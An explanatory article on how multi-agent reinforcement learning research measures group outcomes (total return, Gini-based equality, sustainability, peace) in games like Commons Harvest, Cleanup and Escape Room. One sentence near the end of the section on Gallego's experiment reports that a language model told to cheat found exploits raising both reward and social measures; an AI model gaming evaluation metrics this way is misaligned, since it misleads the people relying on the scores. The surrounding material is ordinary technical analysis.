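# Social outcome metrics for evaluating agents in sequential social dilemmas

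## The games and the four original measures

Social outcome metrics describe how a group of learning agents fares as a whole, rather than how any one agent scores. They are used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. They matter most when the agents' interests partly conflict, such as when several agents draw on one stock of food or all benefit from work that only some of them do. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) set out four measures that researchers still start from: total return, equality, sustainability and peace.

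### Agents, returns and dilemmas

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes part of a game, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and it learns by adjusting that policy to increase its reward. An episode is one play of the game from reset to end, usually 1,000 discrete time steps. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode.

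Most of the experiments involve independent learners. Each agent learns only from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe this as a kind of bounded rationality. No agent reasons about what the others are learning, so it experiences their learning only as changes in its environment.

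The Prisoner's Dilemma is a minimal example of a social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting. Two self-interested players will therefore both defect and get 2 points in total, when they could have had 6 by cooperating.

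Leibo and colleagues objected that real cooperation is seldom a single choice like this. It is a property of a whole course of behaviour, it comes in degrees, and an agent has to learn how to carry it out. They introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game played over many time steps in which policies that pay each agent individually leave the group worse off than cooperation would. Their definition covered two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended it to any number, with three conditions:

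- A group of cooperators earns more per head than a group of defectors.
- Cooperating together also pays better than cooperating while everyone else defects.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating either when few others cooperate (the authors call this fear) or when many do (greed), or in both cases.

These payoffs can't be calculated by hand for a game with a map and a thousand steps, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents under constraints. For example, they removed the cleaning action from some agents to guarantee that those agents would free-ride. They then plotted what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other cooperators. This kind of plot is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

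### Four games

Most of the evidence comes from four games. In three of them, agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect.

Commons Harvest (also "Harvest" or "the commons game") is about restraint. Apples grow back faster when more apples stand nearby. In the version of Perolat and colleagues, an empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing a new apple if more than four others stand within a radius of two squares, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and 0% with none. A patch that the agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the episode ends. The group benefits when agents leave some apples standing, but other agents can take any apple that one agent leaves.

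In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow in an orchard some distance away. Hughes and colleagues start each episode with just enough waste to stop growth entirely, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the cleaner has to leave the orchard to do it, while the new apples go to whoever stayed behind. Economists would call this a public goods problem, where individuals must give something up to provide something that everyone shares. Commons Harvest is a commons problem, where individuals are tempted to use up a shared resource that already exists.

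Gathering is the oldest of the four games. It differs from the others because its apples return after a fixed delay however many the agents take, so the agents cannot exhaust them. Agents are instead tempted to hit each other with a beam. In the original two-player game of Leibo and colleagues, an agent that hits its rival twice removes it for a while and has the apples to itself. Hitting earns no reward directly, and the agents learned to do it mostly where apples were scarce or where a hit kept the rival away for long. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses a larger version with ten agents and apples that return after 25 steps.

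*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Escape Room, a game without apples, as a small test of whether some agents will accept a loss so that others can gain. In the version used in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent stays put, pulls a lever or goes to a door in each step. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If at least half the agents, rounded up, pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent standing there earns 10. An episode lasts at most five steps. With five agents, three have to pull the lever while the other two go to the door, so the group can earn at most 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Pulling the lever only benefits other agents, so selfish learners don't pull it and the whole group earns 0.

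### The same name, different rules

Each of these names covers several games, whose rules differ in ways that change the scores. In five-agent Escape Room, for example, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* gives the optimum as 17, whereas *IQ-Flow* (2023) gives 28 because only two of its five agents have to pull the lever. In the original version by Yang and colleagues, agents also lose 1 for moving while too few are at the lever. Learners that run for a closed door therefore finish below zero, whereas they would finish with exactly zero under the 2026 rules.

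Commons Harvest also varies. Hughes and colleagues use slower regrowth, capped at 5% per step. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a software suite for such games, offers three layouts: an open field, rooms with a single entrance that one agent can defend, and rooms with two entrances that require two defenders.

The beam makes the largest difference. It appears in all three apple games, and it does quite different things.

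| Game | Version | Agents | What a successful hit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Leibo and colleagues | 2 | The second hit removes the target for a set time; no change to either score |
| Gathering | Gallego | 10 | The second hit removes the target for 25 steps |
| Commons Harvest | Perolat and colleagues | 12 | Removes the target for 25 steps; no change to either score |
| Commons Harvest | Hughes and colleagues | 5 | Costs the user 1 and the target 50 |
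| Commons Harvest | Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | Costs the user 1 and the target 50 |
| Cleanup | Hughes and colleagues | 5 | Costs the user 1 and the target 50 |
| Cleanup | Gallego | 10 | Costs the user 1 and the target 50, and removes the target for 25 steps |

A time-out beam removes its target from the game temporarily, while a fining beam lowers the scores of both its user and its target. In the laboratory experiments that inspired Perolat and colleagues' game, human participants could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues chose a time-out beam instead because they thought removal was more realistic, as it acts inside the game and not only on the scores. The target loses the apples it might have picked during its 25 steps out of the game, and the user loses the time it spent chasing and aiming.

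With a fining beam, conflict directly lowers returns. Each hit takes 51 points from the group, as much as 51 apples are worth, so a group can harvest well and still have a very low total. But a fine leaves everyone on the map, so a count of agents in play doesn't detect it. Gallego's Cleanup has both effects at once, and it also deducts 1 point for each use of the cleaning beam, which the original does not. Cleanup scores from different papers can be compared only after checking these details.

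### Why one agent's score is a poor guide

Return is a good measure of performance for an agent alone in its environment. Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small Commons Harvest map, and its return rose until it had learned a nearly optimal harvesting route. The agent benefited from restraint because no other agent was there to take the apples it left.

They then put a group of independent learners on a larger map. The agents learned to head for the densest patches and harvest them quickly, but because all of them did so, they stripped the patches before the apples could grow back. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training, when they moved at random. The numbers recovered only as the agents learned to remove one another with the beam. During the decline, each agent was becoming a more competent harvester, but its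 return alone would have suggested that learning had failed.

The sum of all agents' returns is a useful measure, but it doesn't show how the returns are divided among agents or spread over time. In the five-agent Escape Room, the optimal total of 17 consists of 10 for each of two agents and minus 1 for each of the other three, so most of the group lost by taking part. A Commons Harvest group that collects 300 apples may have picked them at an even pace and left a healthy orchard, or picked them early and spent the rest of the episode on bare ground.

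Perolat and colleagues concluded that in systems with mixed incentives there is "no scalar metric that can adequately track the state of the system", a scalar being a single number. Hughes and colleagues repeated the sentence almost word for word a year later. Neither paper proves it. The 2017 experiment shows only that individual returns, followed over training, do not reveal events as large as the collapse of the resource. A single number that combines the total with its distribution might be enough to rank outcomes. However, it would still give the same value to groups that arrived there in different ways, and a researcher who wants to know what went wrong needs to tell those groups apart.

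In Cleanup, a group with too few cleaners and a group with too many can earn the same average reward, although the remedies are opposite. The other measures can separate the two cases. Sustainability is low when there are too few cleaners, because apples run short, and equality is low when there are too many, because the cleaners lose reward while the harvesters collect it. Gallego had language models write a program that all ten agents ran, and then revise it three times. After each round, Gallego gave the model either the average reward alone or the average reward plus the four measures, with instructions in both cases to maximise reward per agent. In Cleanup, the programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the group 2.75 per step with the extra measures and 1.79 without them. In Gathering, which lacks the ambiguity, the figures were 4.59 and 4.58.

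One would expect this pattern if the measures carry information that the reward does not. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because each setting had only three runs and the Cleanup results overlap, ranging from 1.44 to 3.49 with the measures and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them. The design also does not separate the effects of the individual measures.

### The four measures

Perolat and colleagues proposed the following.

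- Total return is the sum of all agents' returns, which they call the utilitarian metric or efficiency and divide by the length of the episode.
- The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns, a standard measure of inequality, so that 1 means everyone earned the same.
- The sustainability score is the average time step at which agents collect positive reward, so a low value means that they did most of their harvesting early.
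- The peace score is the average number of agents in play, that is, not sitting out a time-out.

Shortly before the four measures were introduced, Leibo and colleagues tracked behaviour alongside reward in Gathering, measuring aggression by how often agents fired the beam while both were in play. The 2017 paper added a set of measures covering output, distribution, timing and conflict. Two of these, sustainability and peace, suit Commons Harvest much better than other games, because sustainability requires a resource that can run out and peace requires a time-out beam. Escape Room has only a few steps and no beam, so neither measure is very informative there, and Mohamed and colleagues instead report how often each agent gets out of the door.

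Later researchers have adapted the four measures accordingly. Hughes and colleagues, whose agents used a fining beam, dropped peace and counted the waste that agents cleared from the river. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) kept total return, changed the denominator in the equality formula, and replaced the other two measures with the amount of cleaning done and how evenly the agents shared it. Guo and colleagues, who also hold that return alone cannot capture behaviour, use a separate count for each game, such as apples left on the map in Commons Harvest.

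The four original measures are still in use. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports all of them for twelve-agent Harvest, and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) does so for ten-agent Cleanup and four-agent Gathering. Other papers use only some of them. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which has language models play variants of Cleanup and Harvest, plots mean return against the Gini coefficient. Mohamed and colleagues report total return, as well as sustainability for Commons Harvest, but they measure how returns are distributed by the worst-off agent's return and the geometric mean of the returns.

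The labels have changed along with the formulas. P stands for peace in the 2017 paper and for waste cleared in the paper by Hughes and colleagues. "Efficiency" usually means total return, but Wei and colleagues also use it for reward earned per unit of cleaning.

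## Total return: what the group earns

Perolat and colleagues write total return as U = E[ΣRᵢ / T], where Rᵢ is the return of agent i, Σ adds up the returns of all N agents, T is the number of time steps in the episode, and E takes the average over episodes. They describe U as an "average over players", which would mean dividing by N, but the formula divides by T. Hughes and colleagues repeated both the formula and the wording a year later.

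Papers report the group's return as a plain total, per time step, or per agent (per-capita return). Converting between these requires only the number of agents N and the episode length T. In five-agent Cleanup, one method that Mohamed and colleagues tested earned a total of 1,530 in a 1,000-step episode, which is 1.53 per step or 306 per agent. The table converts four Cleanup results, all from 1,000-step episodes.

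| Experiment | Agents | Total return | Per time step | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | 3 | 1,010 | 1.01 | 337 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 5 | 1,530 | 1.53 | 306 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | 2,609 | 2.61 | 373 |
| Gallego (best result) | 10 | 2,750 | 2.75 | 275 |

All three scales rank groups identically when N and T are fixed, but they can rank them differently when group size changes. In the first three rows, which come from the same kind of learner, the total grows 2.6-fold between three agents and seven, but the average agent earns only about a tenth more.

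In Commons Harvest, extra agents can even lower the total. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, started with one agent on the map and added others one at a time. The lone agent achieved the highest total. Groups of two to four still did well in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples. Two agents together earned less than one alone, so the average return per agent had more than halved by the time the second agent was added, even though groups of that size still did well.

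Episode length needs the same care. Willis and colleagues used episodes of 2,000 steps. Perolat and colleagues give 1,000 steps in their description of the game but 1,100 in their results, so converting their per-step figures back into apples could give a total that is off by 10%.

Total return also differs slightly from what the agents learn to maximise. The 2017 formula counts an apple as 1 whenever an agent eats it, but agents discount later rewards during training. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Mohamed and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. So even agents that learn from the group's reward are not learning to maximise exactly the total return. Willis and colleagues add up discounted returns, so late apples also count for less in their total.

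### What the sum includes

The sum includes every reward and penalty in the game, such as 1 for an apple, −1 for pulling the lever in Escape Room and −50 for being hit by a fining beam. It equals the number of apples eaten only if nothing else in the game affects the score.

Total return leaves out the rewards and penalties that researchers add for training. Hughes and colleagues trained agents with inequity aversion, so each agent learned from its own reward minus a penalty for earning less than the others, a penalty for earning more, or both. In a group of N agents, the penalty for being behind is α/(N−1) times the sum of the agent's shortfalls against the others, measured on a running total in which older rewards fade. They got their strongest results with α = 5. At that setting, an agent that is 2 points behind each of four others has 5/4 × 8 = 10 points deducted from its learning signal,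 although it has lost nothing in the game. If total return included these deductions, groups trained in different ways would no longer be measured on the same scale.

Payments between agents cancel out in the group total. In experiments where agents can reward one another, Yang and colleagues report each agent's game reward plus the incentives it received minus those it gave. Summing these across the group leaves only the game reward. The same holds for reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other N−1 agents. Each point is split into one portion of s and N−1 portions of (1−s)/(N−1), which add up to 1, so if the total rises after agents start sharing, they must be playing differently.

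### Saving apples by fining

In Commons Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found that agents averse to being behind kept the orchard alive, and that even one such agent among five could be enough. These agents used the fining beam, which makes the target lose 49 points more than the user. Fining an agent that is ahead therefore narrows the gap and reduces the user's penalty for being behind. Agents that overharvest tend to be ahead, so they get fined while they are overharvesting and can learn to stop. When the researchers delayed the penalty for being behind, effective policing no longer emerged.

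The groups ate many more apples than selfish learners and spread their harvest over more of the episode. Their total return was also higher, but it was far lower than the number of apples they ate because, in the paper's words, "huge amounts of collective resource are lost to fines".

The two measures can even rank groups in opposite orders. Suppose one group eats 250 apples before it has stripped the orchard, and never fires. Its total return is 250. Another group preserves the orchard and eats 600 apples, but its members hit one another ten times. Each hit lowers the total return by 51, so the second group's return is 600 − 10 × 51 = 90, about a third of the first group's, even though it ate more than twice as many apples.

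Apples eaten measures how well the group managed the resource. Total return better measures whether the group solved the dilemma, because a social dilemma is defined by what agents earn, and fines reduce earnings. The designers chose the fine of 50, and the same behaviour would have given a much higher total return with a fine of 5. But a smaller fine would probably have deterred less, so the behaviour might not have stayed the same. For the same reason, a researcher can't remove the fines from the record and treat the apples as the group's real earnings, because the fines helped to produce the restraint. It is best to report both apples eaten and total return. Under these rules, dividing the difference between them by 51 also gives the number of hits.

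Mohamed and colleagues trained the same type of inequity-averse agent in a seven-agent Commons Harvest and got a much worse result, a mean total of −1,935 compared with 211 for selfish learners. Only the beam can push a total below zero in this game. The mean is misleading, though, because its 95% interval over eight runs is ±4,576, almost exactly what would result if one run ended near −15,500 and the other seven near zero. Most of these groups probably stopped harvesting, while one fell into constant firing. Since fines can accumulate without limit over an episode, a single run can dominate the average, so the runs are worth examining separately.

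### What counts as a high total

A total return of 211 or 1,530 means little without a comparison. Researchers usually compare it with the best possible total and with the totals earned by a group of selfish learners and a group that acts at random.

Escape Room is simple enough to have a known optimum. If M of the N agents have to pull the lever, the best total return is 10(N − M) − M. This gives 17 with five agents and three at the lever, and 45 with ten agents and five at the lever. One method in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments earned about 16 with five agents and 31 with ten. Its total nearly doubled, but fell from 93% to 69% of the optimum.

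Selfish learners earn about 0 in Escape Room. A group can earn less than that if its agents pull the lever without ever opening the door, and agents that act at random earn slightly more. If five agents each pick one of the three actions at random, the group loses 1.67 on average in the first step from pulling the lever, but it gains 1.85 on average because enough agents occasionally pull the lever while others stand at the door.

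The apple games have no such formula for the optimum, so researchers often train a group on its combined reward and treat the result as the target. Guo and colleagues report a mean return of 67 for selfish learners and 420 for agents with a common reward in the open-field version of Commons Harvest. In Cleanup, the figures are 0 and 970. But a group can exceed this target. The return in Cleanup rose to 1,780 when each agent valued another agent's reward half as much as its own. A likely reason is that an agent with a common reward has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and receives the reward even when the others do all the work. Hughes and colleagues rejected common reward as a baseline partly for this reason.

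Willis and colleagues work around the problem by defining full cooperation as matching the total of a group trained on its combined reward. In their analysis, however, they compare each level of sharing with the level that achieved the highest mean.

Another option is to rescale scores between two reference points. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent tests, usually sets 0 at the score of a random agent and 1 at the score of an "exploiter", an agent trained selfishly on the test scenario itself. These scores are per-capita returns of the agents under test, excluding their partners. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which analyses a contest based on the suite, describes a scale where a score above 1 is better than the best baseline and a score below 0 is worse than the worst baseline.

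These scales can mislead when an end point is unusually high or low. In one cooking scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the random agent beat every other agent. In the game Coins, it did so badly that every other agent looked strong. For example, if the random agent scores −100 and the exploiter scores 10, an agent that scores 0 gets a rescaled score of 0.91.

Commons Harvest is the game where random play is hardest to beat. When Perolat and colleagues began training, their agents moved at random, and the group's total return was already close to its peak. After the collapse and recovery described earlier, it ended only slightly above that starting level. Random agents eat only the apples they happen to bump into, so they harvest slowly, as restrained agents would. Most patches therefore stay dense, and dense patches grow back fastest.

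Later experiments showed the same pattern. The selfish agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) did well near the start of training, then earned less as they became more efficient at collecting apples. Wei and colleagues found that the total return of both selfish and inequity-averse learners peaked early and then settled at a much lower level. Stopping training at the peak would have made selfish learning appear to work in this game. Reports of Commons Harvest results should therefore include the whole training curve and the score of a group of random agents.

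### Opposite mistakes, same total

A low total shows that a group is doing badly but not why. This problem motivated the experiment described earlier, in which Gallego had language models revise a program after seeing either the average reward alone or the average reward plus the four measures. The program is a Python function that takes the full state of the game and an agent's number and returns that agent's next action. After automatic checks for unsafe code and crashes, each version plays five episodes with different random seeds, and the model then receives its code and the results.

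Besides Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gallego tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the mean total return per time step for both models.

| Game | Model | First draft | Revised with reward only | Revised with reward and measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
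| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

For comparison, a hand-written program that always walks to the nearest apple and never cleans earned 0.10 in Cleanup and 1.29 in Gathering. Revision helped greatly in every case, but the extra measures made a clear difference only in Cleanup.

Gallego explains that too little and too much cleaning can produce the same total. Suppose a few cleaners spend 200 points on cleaning and the orchard yields 1,000 apples, while a larger team spends 1,000 points and the orchard yields 1,800. Both groups earn 800. The first needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer, but this can't be inferred from the total alone. Sustainability and equality scores would help a model distinguish the two cases. In Gathering, the agents mainly need to stay out of one another's way, and the reward alone shows whether a revision has helped.

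The programs that Gallego prints fit this explanation. The one written with the extra measures assigns more cleaners as pollution rises and moves them to where the beam will clear the most waste. The one written with reward alone lets only four of the ten agents clean, each at a fixed pollution level. With Gemini, the extra measures also coincided with higher equality (0.54 against 0.13) and sustainability (433 against 386) in Cleanup.

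It is less clear which part of the feedback caused the improvement. Total return per step can't have added any information, because with ten agents and 1,000 steps it equals the average reward per agent divided by 100. The improvement could have come from the other three numbers, from the short definitions of the measures, which the models given reward alone did not see, or from both. The definition of sustainability, for instance, mentions whether the group preserves its resources, which is a useful hint even without a number. Runs with the definitions but no values would help to separate the two effects. In a separate test, a model told to cheat found exploits that raised reward and the social measures together, so good scores on all of them don't guarantee that agents played the game as intended.

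### Why total return is the default

Despite these problems, total return is a sensible first number to report. Willis and colleagues use the plain sum as their measure of group welfare because it is common in the literature. The total works in any game with rewards, even one without a beam or a resource that can run out. It still makes sense when some returns are negative, a case in which the equality score can itself be negative. If a change benefits some agents and harms none, the total always goes up.

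If N agents pool their rewards and divide them equally, each receives the total return divided by N. An agent can then earn more only by raising the total, so a perfectly selfish agent would want to maximize the group's total return.

Giving every point equal weight assumes that a point means the same to each agent. In one variant of Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues gave two of the five agents 2 points per apple and the others 1. The total would rise by 1 each time one of these two ate an apple instead of one of the other three, even if the orchard grew no more apples.

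The more serious limit is that the total does not show how rewards are divided among agents. The seven-agent Cleanup groups in the first table earned 2,609, or 373 per agent. Ranked from richest to poorest, their members earned 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0 and 0 on average. In the five-agent groups with a total of 1,530, the poorest agent also earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, the same type of learner earned a total of 657, compared with 211 for selfish agents, but a single agent collected about 560 of the 657.

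## The equality score and the Gini coefficient

The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced in the 1910s and which economists mostly apply to incomes. Perolat and colleagues write the score as:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The vertical bars denote the absolute value of each difference. The double sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents, so it counts every difference twice.

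Suppose three agents earn returns of 60, 30 and 10. The gaps between them are 30, 50 and 20, which add up to 100, or 200 when each pair is counted in both orders. The total return is 100, so the denominator is 2 × 3 × 100 = 600. The Gini coefficient is 200/600 = 0.33, and the equality score is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. The Gini coefficient also equals the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all N² ordered pairs, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the average return.

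The same number can be found geometrically from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the poorest fraction of agents against that fraction. In the example, the poorest third holds 10% and the poorest two thirds hold 40%. If everyone earned the same, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. Here that area is 1/6, so the coefficient is again 0.33.

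If k of the N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the equality score is k/N. For example, a group of ten scores 0.6 if six agents split the whole harvest equally and the other four get nothing, although many other distributions also give 0.6.

### What moves the score

Moving points from a richer agent to a poorer one raises the equality score, as long as the transfer does not reverse their order. If the richest agent in the example gives 5 points to the poorest, the returns become 55, 30 and 15, and the score rises from 0.67 to 0.73.

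Multiplying every return by the same number changes nothing. Agents that earn 6, 3 and 1 score 0.67, just like agents that earn 60, 30 and 10. This is convenient when games pay on different scales, but it also means that a group in which everyone earns 1 gets the same perfect score as a group in which everyone earns 300. In Gallego's Cleanup experiments, the hand-written program that never cleans had an equality score of 0.61, while the best programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.54. The hand-written program's group earned less than 4% as much. (Sen's welfare measure restores the scale by multiplying the average return by the equality score.)

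Adding the same amount to every return changes the score. If each agent in the example gets 100 extra points, the gaps stay at 30, 50 and 20 but the total rises to 400, so the score increases from 0.67 to 0.92. A flat bonus or penalty for every agent therefore affects how equal a group appears.

### The lowest possible score

If no return is negative, equality is lowest when one agent receives the entire total. That agent's return then differs from each of the other N − 1 returns by the whole total, so the Gini coefficient is (N − 1)/N and the equality score is 1/N. This minimum score is 0.5 for two agents, 0.2 for five and about 0.08 for twelve. A score of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible result in a two-player game, but in a group of twelve it could mean that six agents shared everything equally.

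Some researchers remove this dependence by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, which puts the floor at 0 for any group size. Wei and colleagues do so. To convert a score E′ on their scale to the original one, use

E = (1 + (N − 1)E′) / N

They report 0.06 for pairs of Cleanup agents trained on the pair's average reward, which converts to (1 + 0.06)/2 = 0.53 on the scale used by papers that divide by N. Compared directly with those papers' scores, 0.06 would seem far below the usual range, but 0.53 is just above the minimum for two agents. The pairs were still very unequal. With two agents and no negative returns, E′ is twice the poorer agent's share of the total, so the poorer agent got about 3% on average.

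Gini himself divided by N − 1 in 1914, as De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019) point out in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*. But dividing by N − 1 breaks economists' principle of population, under which copying every member of a group should leave inequality unchanged. Suppose one agent in a pair has everything, and the pair is then doubled to four agents, two of whom share everything equally. Dividing by N gives both groups an equality score of 0.5, while dividing by N − 1 raises the score from 0 to 0.33, although half the agents still have nothing.

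Both versions are valid, and they rank groups of the same size identically. The difference between their values is negligible for the thousands of households in an income survey but large for groups of two to twelve agents, so a paper should state which version it uses.

### Negative returns

The formula suited the game Perolat and colleagues chose it for, because agents in that game could gain apples but never lose points. In later games, agents could lose points through fining beams, penalties for cleaning, and levers.

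Suppose the richest of three agents hits the poorest once with a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. The table shows this case for two groups.

| Returns before the hit | Equality before | Returns after the hit | Total after | Equality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61, 20, 0 | 0.50 | 60, 20, −50 | 30 | −1.44 |
| 21, 10, 0 | 0.55 | 20, 10, −50 | −20 | 3.33 |

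In the first group, the gaps after the hit are 40, 110 and 70, which add up to 220, or 440 when counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 30 = 180, so the Gini coefficient is 440/180 = 2.44 and the equality score is 1 − 2.44 = −1.44. In the second group, the gaps add up to 140, or 280 when counted twice, and the denominator is 2 × 3 × (−20) = −120. The Gini coefficient is 280/(−120) = −2.33, and the equality score is 1 − (−2.33) = 3.33.

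The hit made both groups more unequal, yet one score fell far below 0 and the other rose far above 1. A negative total always produces a score of at least 1, because the sum of the gaps can't be negative. It also reverses the measure, so for a given negative total, wider gaps give a higher equality score.

When the total is positive, a score below 0 means that at least one agent finished with a loss. Agents can also finish with a loss when the score is positive, as three do in the optimal outcome of five-agent Escape Room, which has an equality score of 0.22.

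Published results include equality scores outside the normal range. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, so a dedicated cleaner can lose hundreds of points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first drafts averaged an equality score of −3.06, with a low of −15.9. At that low, the average gap between two different agents' returns was about 38 times the average return. If the average score covers 15 episodes, as the description of the experiment suggests, that one episode accounts for about a third of it. Programs from a method that rewrites the model's instructions instead of its code averaged −1.75, which Gallego attributes to free-riding. A negative score means that some agents ended with losses, but not how they incurred them, so it only partly supports this explanation.

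Gallego told the models that saw these scores that 1.0 means perfectly equal and a negative value means highly unequal. This description is fair as long as the total stays positive.

Some of the reported numbers do not fit the printed formula. A simple learning program in the same Cleanup experiment had a negative total in every reported run, which should put its equality score at 1 or above, but its average score was 0.20. Likewise, the first drafts by Gemini 3.1 Pro included a group that lost 2.32 points per step, but the highest equality score among those drafts was 0.73. The code may divide by the absolute value of the total, which would keep every score at or below 1. This would prevent scores like 3.33, but not −15.9.

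### Totals near zero

The largest distortions occur when gains and losses almost cancel. Suppose ten agents play Cleanup, where each cleaning action lowers an agent's reward by 1. Three agents clean 300 times each and eat nothing, so each ends with a total reward of −300. The other seven harvest equal amounts. The table shows how the score changes as the harvest gets smaller.

| Return of each harvester | Group total | Equality score |
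|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,200 | −0.05 |
| 200 | 500 | −1.10 |
| 150 | 150 | −5.30 |
| 130 | 10 | −89.30 |
| 125 | −25 | 36.70 |
| 100 | −200 | 5.20 |

The gap between a harvester and a cleaner narrows steadily from 600 points to 400, but the score falls to −89 and then jumps to almost 37 when each harvester eats five fewer apples. It jumps because the denominator passes through zero while the numerator barely changes. Averaging such scores over several runs is risky, because one run with a total near zero can outweigh all the others, and runs on either side of zero pull the average in opposite directions.

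Household income data show the same effect. De Battisti and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient of Italian households' financial capital gains, using the N − 1 version. In 1987, total losses were 8% of total gains and the coefficient was 0.88. In 2014, losses were 59% of gains and the coefficient was 3.38. They left out 2016 because losses exceeded gains that year.

Even without negative returns, the equality score is unreliable when the total return is near zero. If nobody earns anything, as often happens with selfish learners in Cleanup, the formula divides zero by zero. If one agent finds a single apple and the others find none, the score is 1/N, the worst possible, but if every agent finds one, it is 1.

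When average resources are close to zero, the Gini coefficient can be near either end of its range, even for outcomes that are almost the same in practice. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) describes simulations of 50 individuals who paid into shared pools and received equal parts of what the pools produced. Cooperation collapsed and average resources fell to nearly zero on all four types of network tested. On three of them, the Gini coefficient also fell to nearly 0 because everyone was equally poor. On the fourth, it rose to nearly 1 because a handful of individuals still had something.

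Oin and colleagues add a small constant to the average in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. As a result, a group whose members all earn nothing gets a Gini coefficient of 0, or perfect equality. This value is a convention, not a finding, so it is best to leave out the score of a group with almost no return or mark it as undefined.

### Dividing by the sum of absolute returns

The most principled repair is to replace the total in the denominator with the sum of absolute returns, in which a loss of 50 counts as 50. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), in *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*, proposed it for data such as families' financial assets. Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, use it for a simulation in which 30 to 200 agents form and cut ties and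 play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each partner. Each meeting can cost an agent up to 2 points, so agents can finish below zero. Their version of the Gini coefficient is

I = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2(N − 1) Σᵢ |Rᵢ|)

and they set it to 0 when all returns are zero.

This version always lies between 0 and 1, and the proof is short. It can't be negative, because it contains only absolute values. For the upper limit, note that the gap between two numbers is never larger than the sum of their distances from zero:

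|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ≤ |Rᵢ| + |Rⱼ|

When this inequality is summed over all ordered pairs of different agents, each agent appears in 2(N − 1) pairs, N − 1 times as i and N − 1 times as j. The right-hand side therefore adds up to 2(N − 1) Σᵢ |Rᵢ|, which is the denominator, so I ≤ 1. I equals 1 only if at most one agent has a gain, at most one has a loss and all others have zero. The proof works whether the total is positive or negative. With N instead of N − 1 in the denominator, the upper limit is (N − 1)/N, so the equality score has its usual lower limit of 1/N.

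The same inequality bounds the ordinary Gini coefficient. If gains total A and losses total B, with A larger, the coefficient is at most (A + B)/(A − B) on the N − 1 scale. This limit is 1.22 when losses are 10% of gains and 19 when they are 90%. Ten agents can reach an equality score of −15.9 only if the smaller sum is at least about 90% of the larger.

The repaired equality score, with N in the denominator, falls smoothly from 0.58 to 0.48 across the Cleanup groups in the table above. The repaired Gini coefficient for the Italian households rose from 0.75 to 0.88 between 1987 and 2014, while the ordinary one almost quadrupled.

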